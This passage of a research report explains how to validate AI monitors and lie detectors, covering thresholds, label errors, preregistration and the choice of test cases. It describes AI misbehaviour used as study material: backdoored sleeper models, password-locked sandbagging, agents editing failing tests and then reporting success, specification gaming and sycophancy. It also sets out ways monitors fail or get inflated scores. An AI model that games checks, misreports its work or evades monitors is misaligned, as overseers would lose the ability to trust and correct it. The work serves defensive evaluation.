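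The lowest-level claim is that information about the target is accessible in the model's activations. To support it, the developer needs to show that a probe whose design is final ranks positives above negatives on cases outside its training data. A high AUROC on those cases is enough to support this claim.

The next claim is that the probe predicts better than a fair comparator. The comparator must use the same information at the same moment, and the developer must show that the probe's advantage is larger than chance would explain. Transcripts of the same task tend to resemble each other, so the developer must calculate the uncertainty over whole tasks rather than individual transcripts. A thousand transcripts from 20 tasks provide much less evidence than a thousand transcripts that each come from a different task.

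The strongest claim is that an alarm policy is valid, meaning that the monitor does what the operator needs when used with its threshold and its rule for combining steps. The developer sets the threshold on separate data, then measures both error rates on new cases in operational units. The test must include enough positives to estimate the true positive rate (TPR). The developer must also check that the cases used to set the threshold resemble those in the test, and state the costs. Gao required a TPR of at least 80% but did not offer that as a universal standard.

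These levels are a useful check on publications that report an AUROC and recommend deployment. Their order is debatable, though, because Gao allows the highest claim only for a probe that has outperformed its comparator. A probe that catches 95% of misbehaviour with few false alarms is a working alarm even if a text classifier does equally well. The main attraction of the Gemini probes, for example, was their low cost, which is a good reason to use a probe even if it isn't more accurate. A developer who recommends a probe for its cost should state in advance how much less accurate than the comparator it may be.

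Showing that an alarm policy is valid doesn't show that acting on its alarms helps. Gao treats this as a separate question and cites work in which interventions triggered by a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 could reduce an agent's success.

### The cheap monitor beside the costly one

An expensive monitor may be accurate because of a pattern that a much simpler tool could find. If most of the bad transcripts in a test contain the word "delete" and few harmless ones do, a language model that reads every transcript closely and a basic word search will both score well.

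The usual low-compute baseline for text is a classifier based on TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one text and rare across the collection, and ignores most of the word order. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a probe with such a classifier and with a rule that always guesses the more common answer. It counts only the probe's improvement over the better of the two.

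That lead can be small, and its size can't be known without running the comparison. For probes that detect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that a word-based TF-IDF classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe's AUROC on Google's Gemma model and within 0.03 to 0.08 on Meta's Llama. On factual questions with Gemma, the TF-IDF classifier reached 0.97. By contrast, a TF-IDF classifier did significantly worse than the best kind of probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025).

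It is tempting to conclude from a probe's lead that the activations hold information that the text lacks. Gao shows why this doesn't follow. A model calculates its activations from the text by a fixed procedure, so anyone who has the text O could in principle compute the activations A. Once O is known, A tells nothing further about the target Y, which information theory writes as

I(Y; A | O) = 0

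An ideal classifier with access to the text would do at least as well as any probe. Actual text classifiers are far from ideal, and a probe can beat them because the model has already done much of the interpretation. Such a result shows that the probe predicts better than that particular classifier, but not that the model has a hidden intention.

The argument holds only if O includes everything the model read. In the sycophancy comparison, the TF-IDF classifier read only the responses, whereas a model's activations on a response normally also depend on the prompt. Part of the probe's advantage may come from that extra information. A fairer comparison would give the classifier the prompt too.

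Extra information can also make a monitor worse at the job in question. Among the monitors Pramod and colleagues tested, one read only the agent's current message and another read the whole conversation. On split-up harmful tasks, the current-message monitor had a lower AUROC (0.90 against 0.96), but its first flag fell in the right period in 33.4% of cases, compared with 16.6% for the other. A developer who compared them only on AUROC would have picked the one with worse timing.

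### Fixing the analysis before opening the test data

Even with all eight fields filled in, a developer can still try several analyses and report the most flattering result. The most obvious opportunity is in choosing the threshold, and medical researchers have measured the effect. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) pooled data on 44,503 people who had answered a nine-question depression questionnaire, 4,541 of whom had major depression. The researchers drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes, and in each sample chose the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. On average, this overstated sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 people and by 1.8 points in samples of 1,000.

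The cutoff that performs best in a sample does so partly by chance, and chance matters more when there are few positives. A sample of 100 contained only about ten people with depression, and even that is more positives than many tests of AI monitors can collect for a rare failure. Pramod and colleagues found a similar effect in their benchmark. When they chose thresholds on separate data instead of the test data, the share of well-timed flags on split-up tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average for monitors run on one model.

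Someone validating a prompted monitor has many more choices to make, including the wording of its instructions, the model version, the number of retries and how to treat unreadable answers. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) shows how much such choices can change a result. The paper's simulation tested whether a language model's estimates shift towards a number mentioned earlier, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so someone who reported only a few of the combinations could have supported almost any conclusion.

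The remedy is preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data or, for a monitor, before opening the test set. In the running example, the developer might register the monitor's version and instructions, a threshold of 0.7, the transcript as the unit and TPR as the main metric. To pass, the monitor might have to flag at least 80% of bad transcripts and no more than 1% of harmless ones. The plan should also specify whether only the observed rates must meet these limits or their entire confidence intervals must too, since a monitor could easily pass the first rule and fail the second in a small test. Gao's procedure also requires that the test data be used only once and that failed runs stay in the results.

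Many researchers worry that preregistration would hinder discovery. Some important findings about AI came from behaviour that nobody was looking for, and Vaccaro accepts the concern that mandatory preregistration "could kill serendipity". The reply is that researchers may explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) holds that exploratory work needs no preregistration, because it aims to find out what is possible. The label matters because presenting an exploratory finding as a planned test makes people too confident in it, as *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) points out.

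Labelling doesn't remove the pressure on researchers. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) raises the possibility that preregistration could become a badge of honour and that supervisors could steer students away from exploratory projects. This worry is reasonable for a research field as a whole, but it applies much less to the final test of a monitor. The developer can explore freely on the tuning data, and the monitor's design should be settled before anyone relies on an error rate.

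Plans can also allow for changes. Under Vaccaro's template, for example, researchers can switch to harder cases if a pilot shows accuracy above 90%, as long as they write that rule down first. They can also depart from the plan later if they disclose and justify the change. Gao disclosed and justified such a change after noticing that the stored code raised an alarm when a score equalled the threshold, although the statistical guarantee required the score to exceed it. The correction changed none of the test decisions.

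A dishonest developer could still run the test in secret, adjust the monitor and then register the plan. Vaccaro would require researchers to submit a history of their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried, but concedes that people can lie about it. A better safeguard for monitor testing is to have an outside party keep the labelled test cases and release them only after the developer has handed over the finished monitor and its threshold.

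## Obtaining labels that can be trusted

Even when an outside party holds the test cases, the results are only as reliable as the reference labels. A wrong label makes a correct verdict count as an error and a mistaken one count as a success.

### What wrong labels do to error rates

Suppose a test set for the monitor in the running example has 1,000 transcripts labelled harmless, and 20 of them (2%) contain misbehaviour that nobody noticed. A perfect monitor would flag all 20. These would count as false alarms, giving a false positive rate (FPR) of 2%, although the true rate is zero. A company planning from that figure would expect about 2,000 false alarms a week and might reject the monitor.

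For an imperfect monitor, the measured rate is a mixture. If a share e of the labelled negatives are really positives, and the monitor flags them as often as it flags other positives, then

measured FPR = (1 − e) × FPR + e × TPR

The monitor in the running example has a true positive rate (TPR) of 90% and an FPR of 1%. With e at 2%, its measured FPR would be 2.8%, nearly three times the true rate. Mistakes among the labelled positives also lower the measured TPR. If 10% of the labelled positives are really harmless, a perfect monitor will appear to miss 10% of the harmful cases.

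Wrong labels can also make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose a language model labels the test transcripts and misses 20 of the 120 positives, and a monitor that uses the same model misses the same 20. If the monitor flags the other 100 and nothing else, it scores a TPR of 100% with no false alarms, but its real TPR is 100 out of 120, or 83%.

Labelling errors do the most damage when positives are rare. If 100 of a week's 100,000 transcripts are bad, a reviewer who labels 99% of bad transcripts and 99% of harmless ones correctly would mark 99 bad ones and 999 harmless ones as misbehaviour. A perfect monitor would flag only 99 of those 1,098 transcripts, so its measured TPR would be 9%. On ordinary traffic, someone therefore has to check every positive label again before using it to score a monitor.

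### Six sources of labels

| Source | What it can establish | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Failures inserted on purpose | The planted failure is there | Untouched cases may contain failures nobody noticed |
| Outcomes checked by a program | A file is gone, or an answer differs from the key | The key may be wrong, and the check ignores intent |
| Expert judgement | Whether an action was reasonable in context | Experts disagree and cannot observe beliefs |
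| Another language model | A verdict on each of thousands of cases | Its mistakes may match the monitor's |
| The model's own written reasoning | A plan to mislead, where the model wrote one down | Unwritten deception gets the label "honest" |
| A model trained to misbehave | The trained behaviour occurs | The model may not believe what the label assumes |

A tester who adds an unrequested deletion to a harmless transcript knows exactly where the misbehaviour is. Telling a model to misbehave gives weaker labels, because the model may not comply. In the lie-detection data that Goyal and colleagues used, a reply therefore counts as a lie only if the instructions told the model to deceive, the model answered incorrectly, and it otherwise answers that question correctly.

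Programs can reliably label events, such as whether a command deleted a file, but their labels are less reliable when they depend on an answer key that people wrote. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the answer key of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, which researchers use to provoke lies from models. The model marked 20% of the listed answers as wrong and another 10% of the questions as having several defensible answers or none. Manual spot checks found a similarly high error rate, so about a third of the set may be mislabelled.

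A change of answer is also poor evidence of a lie, because models sometimes change their answers at random. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) first labelled a model sycophantic whenever its answer moved towards the user's opinion, which included random changes that happened to go that way. Repeated sampling helps rule out random changes. For maths problems, *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) counted a model as lying only if it was right at least 75% of the time under one condition and its accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower under the other.

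To clean up their labels, Hopkins and colleagues gave GPT-5 the transcripts and background information about each case. This changed about 25% of the labels overall, and 46% in a category where models favour text presented as their own. The team chose GPT-5 from five candidate judges by comparing each with one human annotator on only five to ten cases per category. GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on all ten sycophancy cases, but with so few cases the true agreement rate could be as low as 69%.

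The same comparison shows why agreement among language models is weak evidence that they are right. On transcripts of games, each of the five judges agreed with the majority verdict at least 95% of the time, but that verdict matched the human's in only 60% of cases. The samples are tiny and the human may have been wrong, but a developer who checked only whether the judges agreed with one another would have missed their disagreement with the human.

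### Why deception is the hard case

None of these sources shows directly what a model believes or intends, and a label for deception depends on both. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers do not yet have the examples needed to test a deception detector. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to make someone believe something false in order to bring about some outcome. They set aside flattery and similar faults because developers can measure and correct those from behaviour alone, whereas a strategic deceiver might behave well whenever it suspects a test.

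The argument starts from the fact that an animal can mislead without intending to. A stick insect's body fools predators, but the insect can't stop looking like a twig. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then go and play in the garden. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably not reasoning about what the owner believes. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the opponent will think.

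Many test models are closer to having a learned reflex than to deceiving strategically. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a trigger phrase appeared, and other researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to users called Alice. The second model could be trying to make Alice believe something false, but a learned response to her name explains its behaviour equally well. If the response is a reflex, a detector of strategic deception should not flag it, but a test that labels the wrong answers as deceptive would count this as a missed detection. Smith and colleagues recommend distinguishing the two by changing what the model has reason to think about its audience, then checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

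Role-play can also make labels doubtful. MASK, a benchmark that measures how often models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, puts models into invented situations. In one, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that the facility was secure, but it also added narration, including "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight". Under MASK's rules, that reply is dishonest. Smith and colleagues think Gemini was more likely writing fiction, in which case it was not trying to deceive anyone.

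They also asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to appear in real use. The larger and newer models found most of the MASK prompts much less plausible than real prompts from software developers. When asked who had probably written a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. As the paper acknowledges, the questions themselves may have raised this suspicion, so the answers do not show what a model assumes when nobody asks. The narration is better evidence because Gemini produced it without being asked.

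The remaining difficulty is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Testers usually establish a model's belief by asking a neutral question, then label a later contradiction a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, which this method would label a lie, and it was very hard to get it to drop the claim. It was much less persistent when told to "pretend" to be Qwen, which is evidence against it merely following instructions in the first case. After most MASK prompts, telling Gemini to stop role-playing was enough to make it identify as Gemini again. The simplest explanation is that Gemini came to believe it was Qwen when told so, and its answer was therefore sincere.

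A tester can't find out whether a model is lying by questioning it in the same conversation, because a model that is lying would lie about that too. The evidence has to come from other conversations, and the Qwen case shows that beliefs do not always carry over from one conversation to the next. People can infer what an animal believes because they know roughly what it wants. If a hungry dog ignores a cupboard, it probably doesn't know there is food inside. A language model's wants and beliefs are both uncertain, and in a plain chat there are no actions to compare with its words.

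### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and find each useful but incomplete. The most natural is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model writes that it will mislead the user and then does so, its response can be labelled deceptive with little doubt. They accept such labels for current models, which struggle to carry out complicated deception without writing out the steps. But this method labels a deceptive response as honest whenever the model doesn't write about the deception in its reasoning, so the resulting test can't distinguish a tool that detects deception from one that only detects sentences about it. Future models may also write down less of their reasoning, or write it in a form that people can't read.

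Cooney and colleagues found this bias in their own work. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman, and kept only training examples in which the written reasoning showed the belief. A language model that read the reasoning scored a median balanced accuracy of 0.82, against 0.65 for the best detector that didn't read it. They warn that selecting examples this way partly explains the gap. The problem extends beyond written reasoning, because proving that a model holds a hidden belief is already a kind of lie detection. Any test set that requires such proof leaves out the lies nobody knows how to detect, so it probably overstates how many lies a detector would catch.

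Another workaround is to train a model to deceive, producing what researchers call a model organism. Ordinary training shapes behaviour, so it may well produce a reflex. Researchers can also try to implant a belief by training a model on invented documents that treat it as true. This sometimes fails, especially with implausible beliefs, and checking whether it worked raises the same difficulties as checking any other belief. Training the model to conceal the belief makes the check harder still. Smith and colleagues see most promise in beliefs that affect behaviour even when the model denies them.

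The models that hide a belief about the user's sex are of this type. When asked, one of them denied knowing the user's sex, but it used feminine endings when it translated a first-person sentence into French. On unfamiliar tasks where the belief was relevant, Cooney and colleagues' models acted on it 60% of the time when built on one base model and 78% of the time when built on a newer one. An earlier model from other researchers, trained to believe the user was female, still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

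Most published model organisms have weaker support. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families with openly available weights and concluded that none had strong enough evidence of belief to test a detector meant to support confident claims about beliefs. For three families, including the 56 models of AuditBench, the developers had checked only the behaviour. Many of these models are built on Llama 3.3 70B, whose ordinary version wrongly confessed on four of 22 yes-or-no questions about its aims and training, including one about having a hidden objective. Such confessions are therefore poor evidence about what a trained copy believes.

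Evidence about a single model can also conflict. Wang and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to do maths badly unless the prompt contained a password. To test whether the model knew its answers were wrong, they had it continue each conversation by writing the user's next message. The imagined user pointed out a mistake after 77% of the wrong solutions, but also after 40% of the correct ones. Wang and colleagues describe their evidence that the model knew as significant but not definitive, which seems fair.

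Researchers could instead study deception that nobody set up, for example in agents that carry out long tasks. An agent's actions give evidence about its beliefs that a chatbot's words do not. If a coding agent reads a log of failed tests, edits the tests so that they pass and then reports success, it is hard to argue that the agent was simply mistaken. But odd behaviour in real tasks has many other possible explanations, including habits that training happened to reward, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings. Smith and colleagues are nonetheless optimistic about this approach. It is probably the best one for most developers, since a monitor that catches false reports of success is useful whatever the agent's motive.

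Detectors trained on simple lies may also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues do not deny this, but they object that nobody could confirm it without examples of strategic deception, and that a developer would want confirmation before halting a deployment because of an alarm. The evidence from simpler lies is discouraging. Hopkins and colleagues trained detectors on half of their types of lie and raised the AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95, but it reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half. They point out that bad labels could explain part of that gap, because a detector cannot learn what lies have in common from cases mislabeled as lies.

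### Labelling lies instead of deceptive intent

The last workaround, used by Wang and colleagues, is to ignore intent and label as a lie any statement that the model believes is false. By this definition, a model that is told to answer incorrectly and names Toronto as the capital of France has lied, although it probably deceived no one. They argue that lies in this sense are exactly the false statements that someone could detect using only the model that made them. That will matter if models come to know more than the people who check them. Developers can ignore the flags where false statements are harmless or wanted, as in fiction.

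This is a good reply to the objection about intent, and it makes labelling much easier. But labellers must still establish what the model believes, and Smith and colleagues show that each problem they raised recurs in a new form. A model can produce falsehoods by reflex, it is unclear whether a line of fiction is false at all, and a prompt can still change what the model believes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge such cases but think their test settings mostly avoid them.

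Researchers who label lies disagree about which statements qualify. Wang and colleagues count it as a lie when a model that generally knows a fact states the opposite while momentarily confused. Cooney and colleagues would count the same reply as an error, because they require the model to know at the time that the statement is false. A published TPR for "lies" therefore needs to include the definition used.

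The main benchmark built on this approach is Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. It contains lies and honest replies from four openly available models in seven settings, according to *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage. The settings differ in what the model lies about and why. In one, the instructions tell the model to deceive. In another, researchers trained the model to answer true-or-false questions wrongly whenever the prompt begins with a certain kind of phrase, such as a man's first name or a formal greeting. To establish what a model believed, the researchers asked it the same question several times without pressure to lie. If its answers were consistent, a later answer that contradicted them counted as a lie.

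Cooney and colleagues summarise the results as close to chance in many settings, both for activation probes and for a method that classifies a model from its answers to unrelated questions. The detectors may be poor, or some of the responses labelled as lies may not be lies. Kretschmar and colleagues took the absence of the test's trigger phrases from the training data as evidence against a memorised response. Cooney and colleagues object that a model might still have learned a reflex to formal greetings in general.

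Another setting in Liars' Bench puts WMDP questions to a model that has reason to think the user means harm. For the Llama replies, a language model disputed the official answer in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. A wrong official answer does not necessarily make the label wrong, because whether a reply is a lie depends on what the model believes. But the disputes suggest that many of the questions are ambiguous, and a model may answer an ambiguous question differently for no particular reason. If all the disputed lies were honest replies, a perfect detector would score a TPR of only 66%. Better labels are possible. Cooney and colleagues checked a separate set of questions that Wang and colleagues had made for a similar test, and found no labels they thought were wrong and 15 questions that might be ambiguous.

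An early version of that setting shows the problem of intent. The user said that a correct answer would help build a biological weapon and asked for a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Gemma apparently knew the letter was wrong, but a model that meant to deceive would be unlikely to add that explanation. Kretschmar and colleagues have since made the prompts less heavy-handed.

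High scores on such benchmarks also need careful interpretation. In July 2026, the research group EleutherAI entered a lie-detection contest that used the Liars' Bench definition. Its best method without access to the suspect model's activations had a small language model answer each question itself, then judge whether the suspect's reply was false or misleading. This method reached a mean AUROC of 0.926, largely by checking facts. The group questions how far this counts as lie detection, and expects the method to work less well when the suspect has more knowledge than the judge. It also points out that an agent can mislead by leaving things out of a report, which gives labellers no false statement to label.

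### A labelling procedure

Most monitors look for behavior that is easier to label than deception. The monitor in the running example looks for damaging actions that the user did not ask for, which labelers can usually identify from the record. Labelers still need written criteria for "damaging" and "did not ask for". For example, if a user writes "clean up the project" and the agent deletes an old branch, labelers might disagree about whether the user asked for the deletion. The criteria could state that a deletion counts as requested only if the user named the item or the kind of item.

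The rules that Hopkins and colleagues wrote for their judges are a useful model, especially for edge cases, such as an unsupported claim that nothing in the record contradicts, which does not count as a lie. They also show how easily criteria conflict. They forbid the judge to infer intent, but define one type of lie as "deliberately" leaving out important information. Two careful annotators could reach opposite labels depending on which rule they followed. Labeling a few dozen trial cases, which are then kept out of the test, would expose most such conflicts.

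Two people should then label every case independently, without seeing the monitor's score or flag. An annotator who knows that the monitor raised an alarm tends to look for a reason for it, just as fingerprint examiners adjusted the features they marked to fit their conclusions. But the annotators should see more of the case than the monitor does, including the results of every command. For example, Wang and colleagues studied a model that followed encrypted instructions and denied knowing what they meant, and they gave the decrypted text to the judge that labelled its replies.

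The next step is to measure how far the annotators agree. Suppose they label 200 transcripts, chosen so that misbehaviour is fairly common.

| | B: misbehaviour | B: harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: misbehaviour | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| A: harmless | 10 | 150 | 160 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

They agree on 180 of 200 cases, or 90%, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Each annotator marks 20% of cases as misbehaviour. If they did so at random, both would choose "misbehaviour" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases and "harmless" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, for a total of 68%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

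κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters most when the problem is rare. If each annotator marked four of the 200 transcripts as misbehaviour, with no overlap, they would still agree on 96% of cases. Kappa would be about −0.02, showing that their positive labels are unreliable. Because kappa depends on how common positives are, the developer should also publish the table of counts.

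A third person then adjudicates the 20 disagreements after reading both annotators' reasons but not the monitor's output. The adjudicator should also check a sample of the 180 agreements, since two people can misread the same rule in the same way. If many labels change at this stage, the criteria need rewriting and the annotators need to start again. The original labels should stay on file so that others can recalculate the agreement.

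### Ambiguous cases

Some cases will still be doubtful, but dropping them can make a monitor look more accurate than it is. In the 200 transcripts above, suppose the monitor flags 27 of the 30 that both annotators called misbehaviour and 3 of the 150 that both called harmless, for a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2% on these clear cases. The adjudicator decides that 10 of the 20 disputed transcripts contain misbehaviour, and the monitor flags 5 of those and 4 of the other 10. Including the disputed transcripts lowers the TPR to 80% and raises the FPR to about 4.4%.

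| Cases scored | TPR | FPR |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clear cases only | 27 of 30 (90%) | 3 of 150 (2.0%) |
| All 200 | 32 of 40 (80%) | 7 of 160 (4.4%) |

Leaving out a tenth of the cases halved the miss rate and more than halved the false positive rate. In live use nobody will remove the difficult transcripts beforehand, so the second row is the better guide to performance there. Lie-detection researchers often filter this way, for sound reasons. Hopkins and colleagues used GPT-5 to remove borderline lies, and Cooney and colleagues discarded training examples whose reasoning did not clearly show the belief. Detection rates from such data apply to clear lies and are probably too high for lies in general.

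A developer can reasonably drop a transcript when the evidence can't settle its label, because forcing one would add the kind of error described at the start of this section. The developer can still report the results with all such transcripts counted as positives and again with all of them counted as negatives. If the adjudicator had been unable to decide any of the 20, counting them all as positives would give a TPR of 72% and an FPR of 2%, while counting them all as negatives would give a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 7.1%. The rule for choosing between these treatments belongs in the plan that the developer registers before opening the test data.

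## Choosing the test cases

A developer can make a test easier by leaving out ambiguous cases. Filling the test with cases that almost any monitor would get right has the same effect, even if every case is labelled perfectly.

### How the mix decides the score

In the running example, suppose 80 of the 100 bad transcripts each week are obvious, such as one where an agent wipes a folder nobody mentioned. The other 20 are subtle, such as one where an agent loosens a file permission while fixing something else. The monitor flags 78 of the obvious transcripts and 12 of the subtle ones.

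Suppose also that 2,500 of the 99,900 harmless transcripts are hard negatives, meaning they resemble harmful ones. In one, the agent wipes a folder because the user asked it to. The monitor flags 512 of the hard negatives and 487 of the other 97,400 harmless transcripts. The totals are still 90 catches and 999 false alarms, but four honest testers could report very different rates.

| Test set | TPR | FPR |
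|---|---:|---:|
| Obvious positives and ordinary negatives | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| The mix in a week's traffic | 90.0% | 1.0% |
| Half of each kind | 78.8% | 10.5% |
| Subtle positives and hard negatives | 60.0% | 20.5% |

Each rate is an average over the groups in the test, weighted by their shares. A company whose users often ask for deletions can work out what rates to expect for its own mix of cases only if the developer publishes the rate for each group.

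Testers should sort cases into obvious and subtle before they run the monitor. If they define "hard" as whatever the monitor got wrong, it will score badly on the hard cases by definition. A test built from one monitor's mistakes is also unfair to that monitor in a comparison, because another monitor with just as many weaknesses will fail on different cases.

### What medicine learned about easy comparisons

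Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. It is common in case-control studies, which recruit people known to have a disease separately from people known not to have it. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls unusually healthy, so both sensitivity and specificity come out too high. The samples leave out people with early disease or with another condition that looks like it.

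The best-known measurement of the effect comes from Lijmer and colleagues, who reviewed 184 studies of diagnostic tests in 1999 and found that case-control designs overestimated performance about threefold compared with studies that recruited patients and controls together. Reviews of this kind usually measure performance by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a flag among positives divided by the odds among negatives. For the monitor in the running example, the ratio is (90/10) / (999/98,901), or 891. If an easy test had inflated this figure threefold, the true ratio would be 297. With the TPR still at 90%, the FPR would then be 2.9%, and reviewers would get about 2,900 false alarms a week instead of 999.

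The case-control design remained popular. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe* included 75 studies, 57 of which were case-control studies. The reviewers rated the sampling in all 57 as at high risk of bias because such designs leave out patients who are "difficult to diagnose". *Diagnostic Accuracy of Liquid Biomarkers for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis of Endometrial Cancer* found separately recruited groups in 38 of 56 studies, most of which used healthy controls.

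Sometimes there is no practical alternative to this design. Hyde and colleagues (2016) used it to study hearing screening in schools because so few children had a hearing problem, although they note in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* that researchers advise against it except in the very first evaluation of a test. Developers of AI monitors are usually in the same position. When only one transcript in a thousand is bad, they have to collect or create bad transcripts separately.

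Negatives are easier to choose well. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* identifies two problems with carelessly chosen controls. They may come from a different population than the patients, and if the size of the source population is unknown, the study can't give the probability of disease after a positive result. A test of a monitor has the first problem when it compares invented bad transcripts with real harmless ones. The developer can avoid much of these problems by drawing harmless transcripts at random from the traffic the monitor will read, recording what fraction was drawn, and adding hard negatives as a separate group.

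### Shortcuts

When positives and negatives come from different sources, a monitor can score well without detecting the problem. If the invented bad transcripts average 40 steps and the real harmless ones average 15, a classifier trained on them may just learn that long transcripts are bad. Researchers call this shortcut learning, where a classifier relies on a feature that correlates with the label in its training data but has little to do with what the label means.

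Earlier studies reported considerable success at detecting lies from written text. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) suspected that classifiers were relying on quirks of how each data set was made, and built new data sets with fewer of these quirks.

In two of these, one German and one English, each volunteer first picked a statement they strongly believed and explained why. They then wrote one persuasive argument for that statement and one for its opposite. The second argument counts as deceptive because its author doesn't believe it, whether or not it is true. For example, someone who wrongly thinks that camels store water in their humps is being deceptive when arguing, correctly, that the humps store fat. Because each volunteer wrote both texts on the same topic, neither the topic nor the writer's general style reveals which text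 is deceptive.

The researchers then trained and tested classifiers on these data sets and on four older English ones, always testing on topics absent from the training data. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall. Random guessing scores about 0.5 here. On an older collection of opinions about issues such as abortion and euthanasia, the trained classifiers reached 0.7 to 0.8. On the new data sets they did little better than guessing. With an earlier German set, in which 62% of the texts were deceptive, the trained models used another shortcut and tended to call most texts deceptive.

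The team also checked verbal signs that psychologists associate with lying, such as fewer uses of "I" and less varied vocabulary. None correlated with deception to a statistically significant degree in the new data. Some did in the older data, but only weakly, and one correlation changed direction. A standard software score for how authentic a text sounds was higher for honest texts in two data sets and higher for deceptive texts in the other two. If a classifier learned this cue from the first two data sets, the cue would mislead it on the others.

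Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that earlier success came largely from such quirks. This is plausible but unproven, because they did not train a classifier on one data set and test it on another, and lies about one's moral views may leave more traces than insincere arguments about camels. That difference would less easily explain the cue that changed direction. People with little at stake wrote the texts, so the study provides no direct evidence about whether a deceptive AI system leaves traces in its writing. Either explanation for the earlier success is a reason to test a monitor on data that somebody else collected in a different way.

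Given a simple prompt, language models with no training on the task called most of the new texts truthful. Their explanations show that they often used a different shortcut, treating factual accuracy as a sign of honesty. This can catch liars who say false things, but it misses people who argue insincerely for a true claim.

### Paired cases

The most direct defence against shortcuts is to test on pairs of cases that differ only in whether the agent misbehaves. In the running example, a tester could take a session in which the user asks the agent to list old branches and the agent deletes them, then change the request to "delete old branches". The commands are identical, but the deletion is misbehaviour only in the first version. A monitor that relies on the word "delete" in the commands will flag both versions or neither, so its TPR and FPR on such pairs will be equal and its balanced accuracy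 50%.

AutoMonitor-Bench, the test set by Yang and colleagues, applies this idea on a large scale. It pairs each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a harmless counterpart, giving 3,010 cases. Within a pair, the request normally stays the same and the response changes. The cases fall into three categories, each of which needed its own method of making pairs.

- Safety and permission violations (1,172 cases) include harmful answers and insecure code. The code pairs are a secure and an insecure program for the same task. The question-and-answer pairs are two responses to the same harmful request, one of which human raters had preferred.
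- Sycophancy and bias (962 cases) covers models that give in to a hint. The researchers asked a model a question with a known answer, then asked again with a misleading hint, such as a user who is certain that the answer is D. They kept the question only if the model was right without the hint and switched to the suggested wrong answer with it.
- Specification gaming (876 cases) means satisfying the letter of a task or the way it is scored instead of doing what was wanted. One prompt, for example, tells the model that the system will trust its own report on whether the tests passed. Two annotators had to agree that a response was gaming the task before it counted.

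The researchers ran 22 language models as monitors, 12 proprietary and 10 open. Nearly all cost less than $10 per million output tokens, and newer or more expensive models may do better. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and false alarm rates varied about as widely. The models that missed least tended to raise the most false alarms, as the rankings of seven of them show.

| Monitor | Rank for fewest misses (of 22) | Rank for fewest false alarms (of 22) |
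|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-Mini | 1 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3 | 21 |
| GLM-4.7 | 11 | 3 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 15 | 2 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 19 | 1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22 | 8 |

The correlation between the monitors' miss rates and false alarm rates was −0.54. The fitted line predicts a false alarm rate of about 41% for a monitor that misses 20% of misbehaviour, and about 24% for one that misses 60%. However, some monitors did worse than others on both measures, as Qwen3-0.6B did compared with GLM-4.7.

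Results also varied by category. Safety violations were the easiest to catch, especially when the prompt told the monitor to quote its evidence, but that instruction sharply increased false alarms. Monitors missed a lot of sycophancy but rarely raised false alarms about it, and asking for evidence made little difference. Specification gaming fell in between, with large differences among models. A developer who tested only on safety violations would probably conclude that the monitor was too sensitive, while one who tested only on sycophancy would probably conclude that it wasn't sensitive enough.

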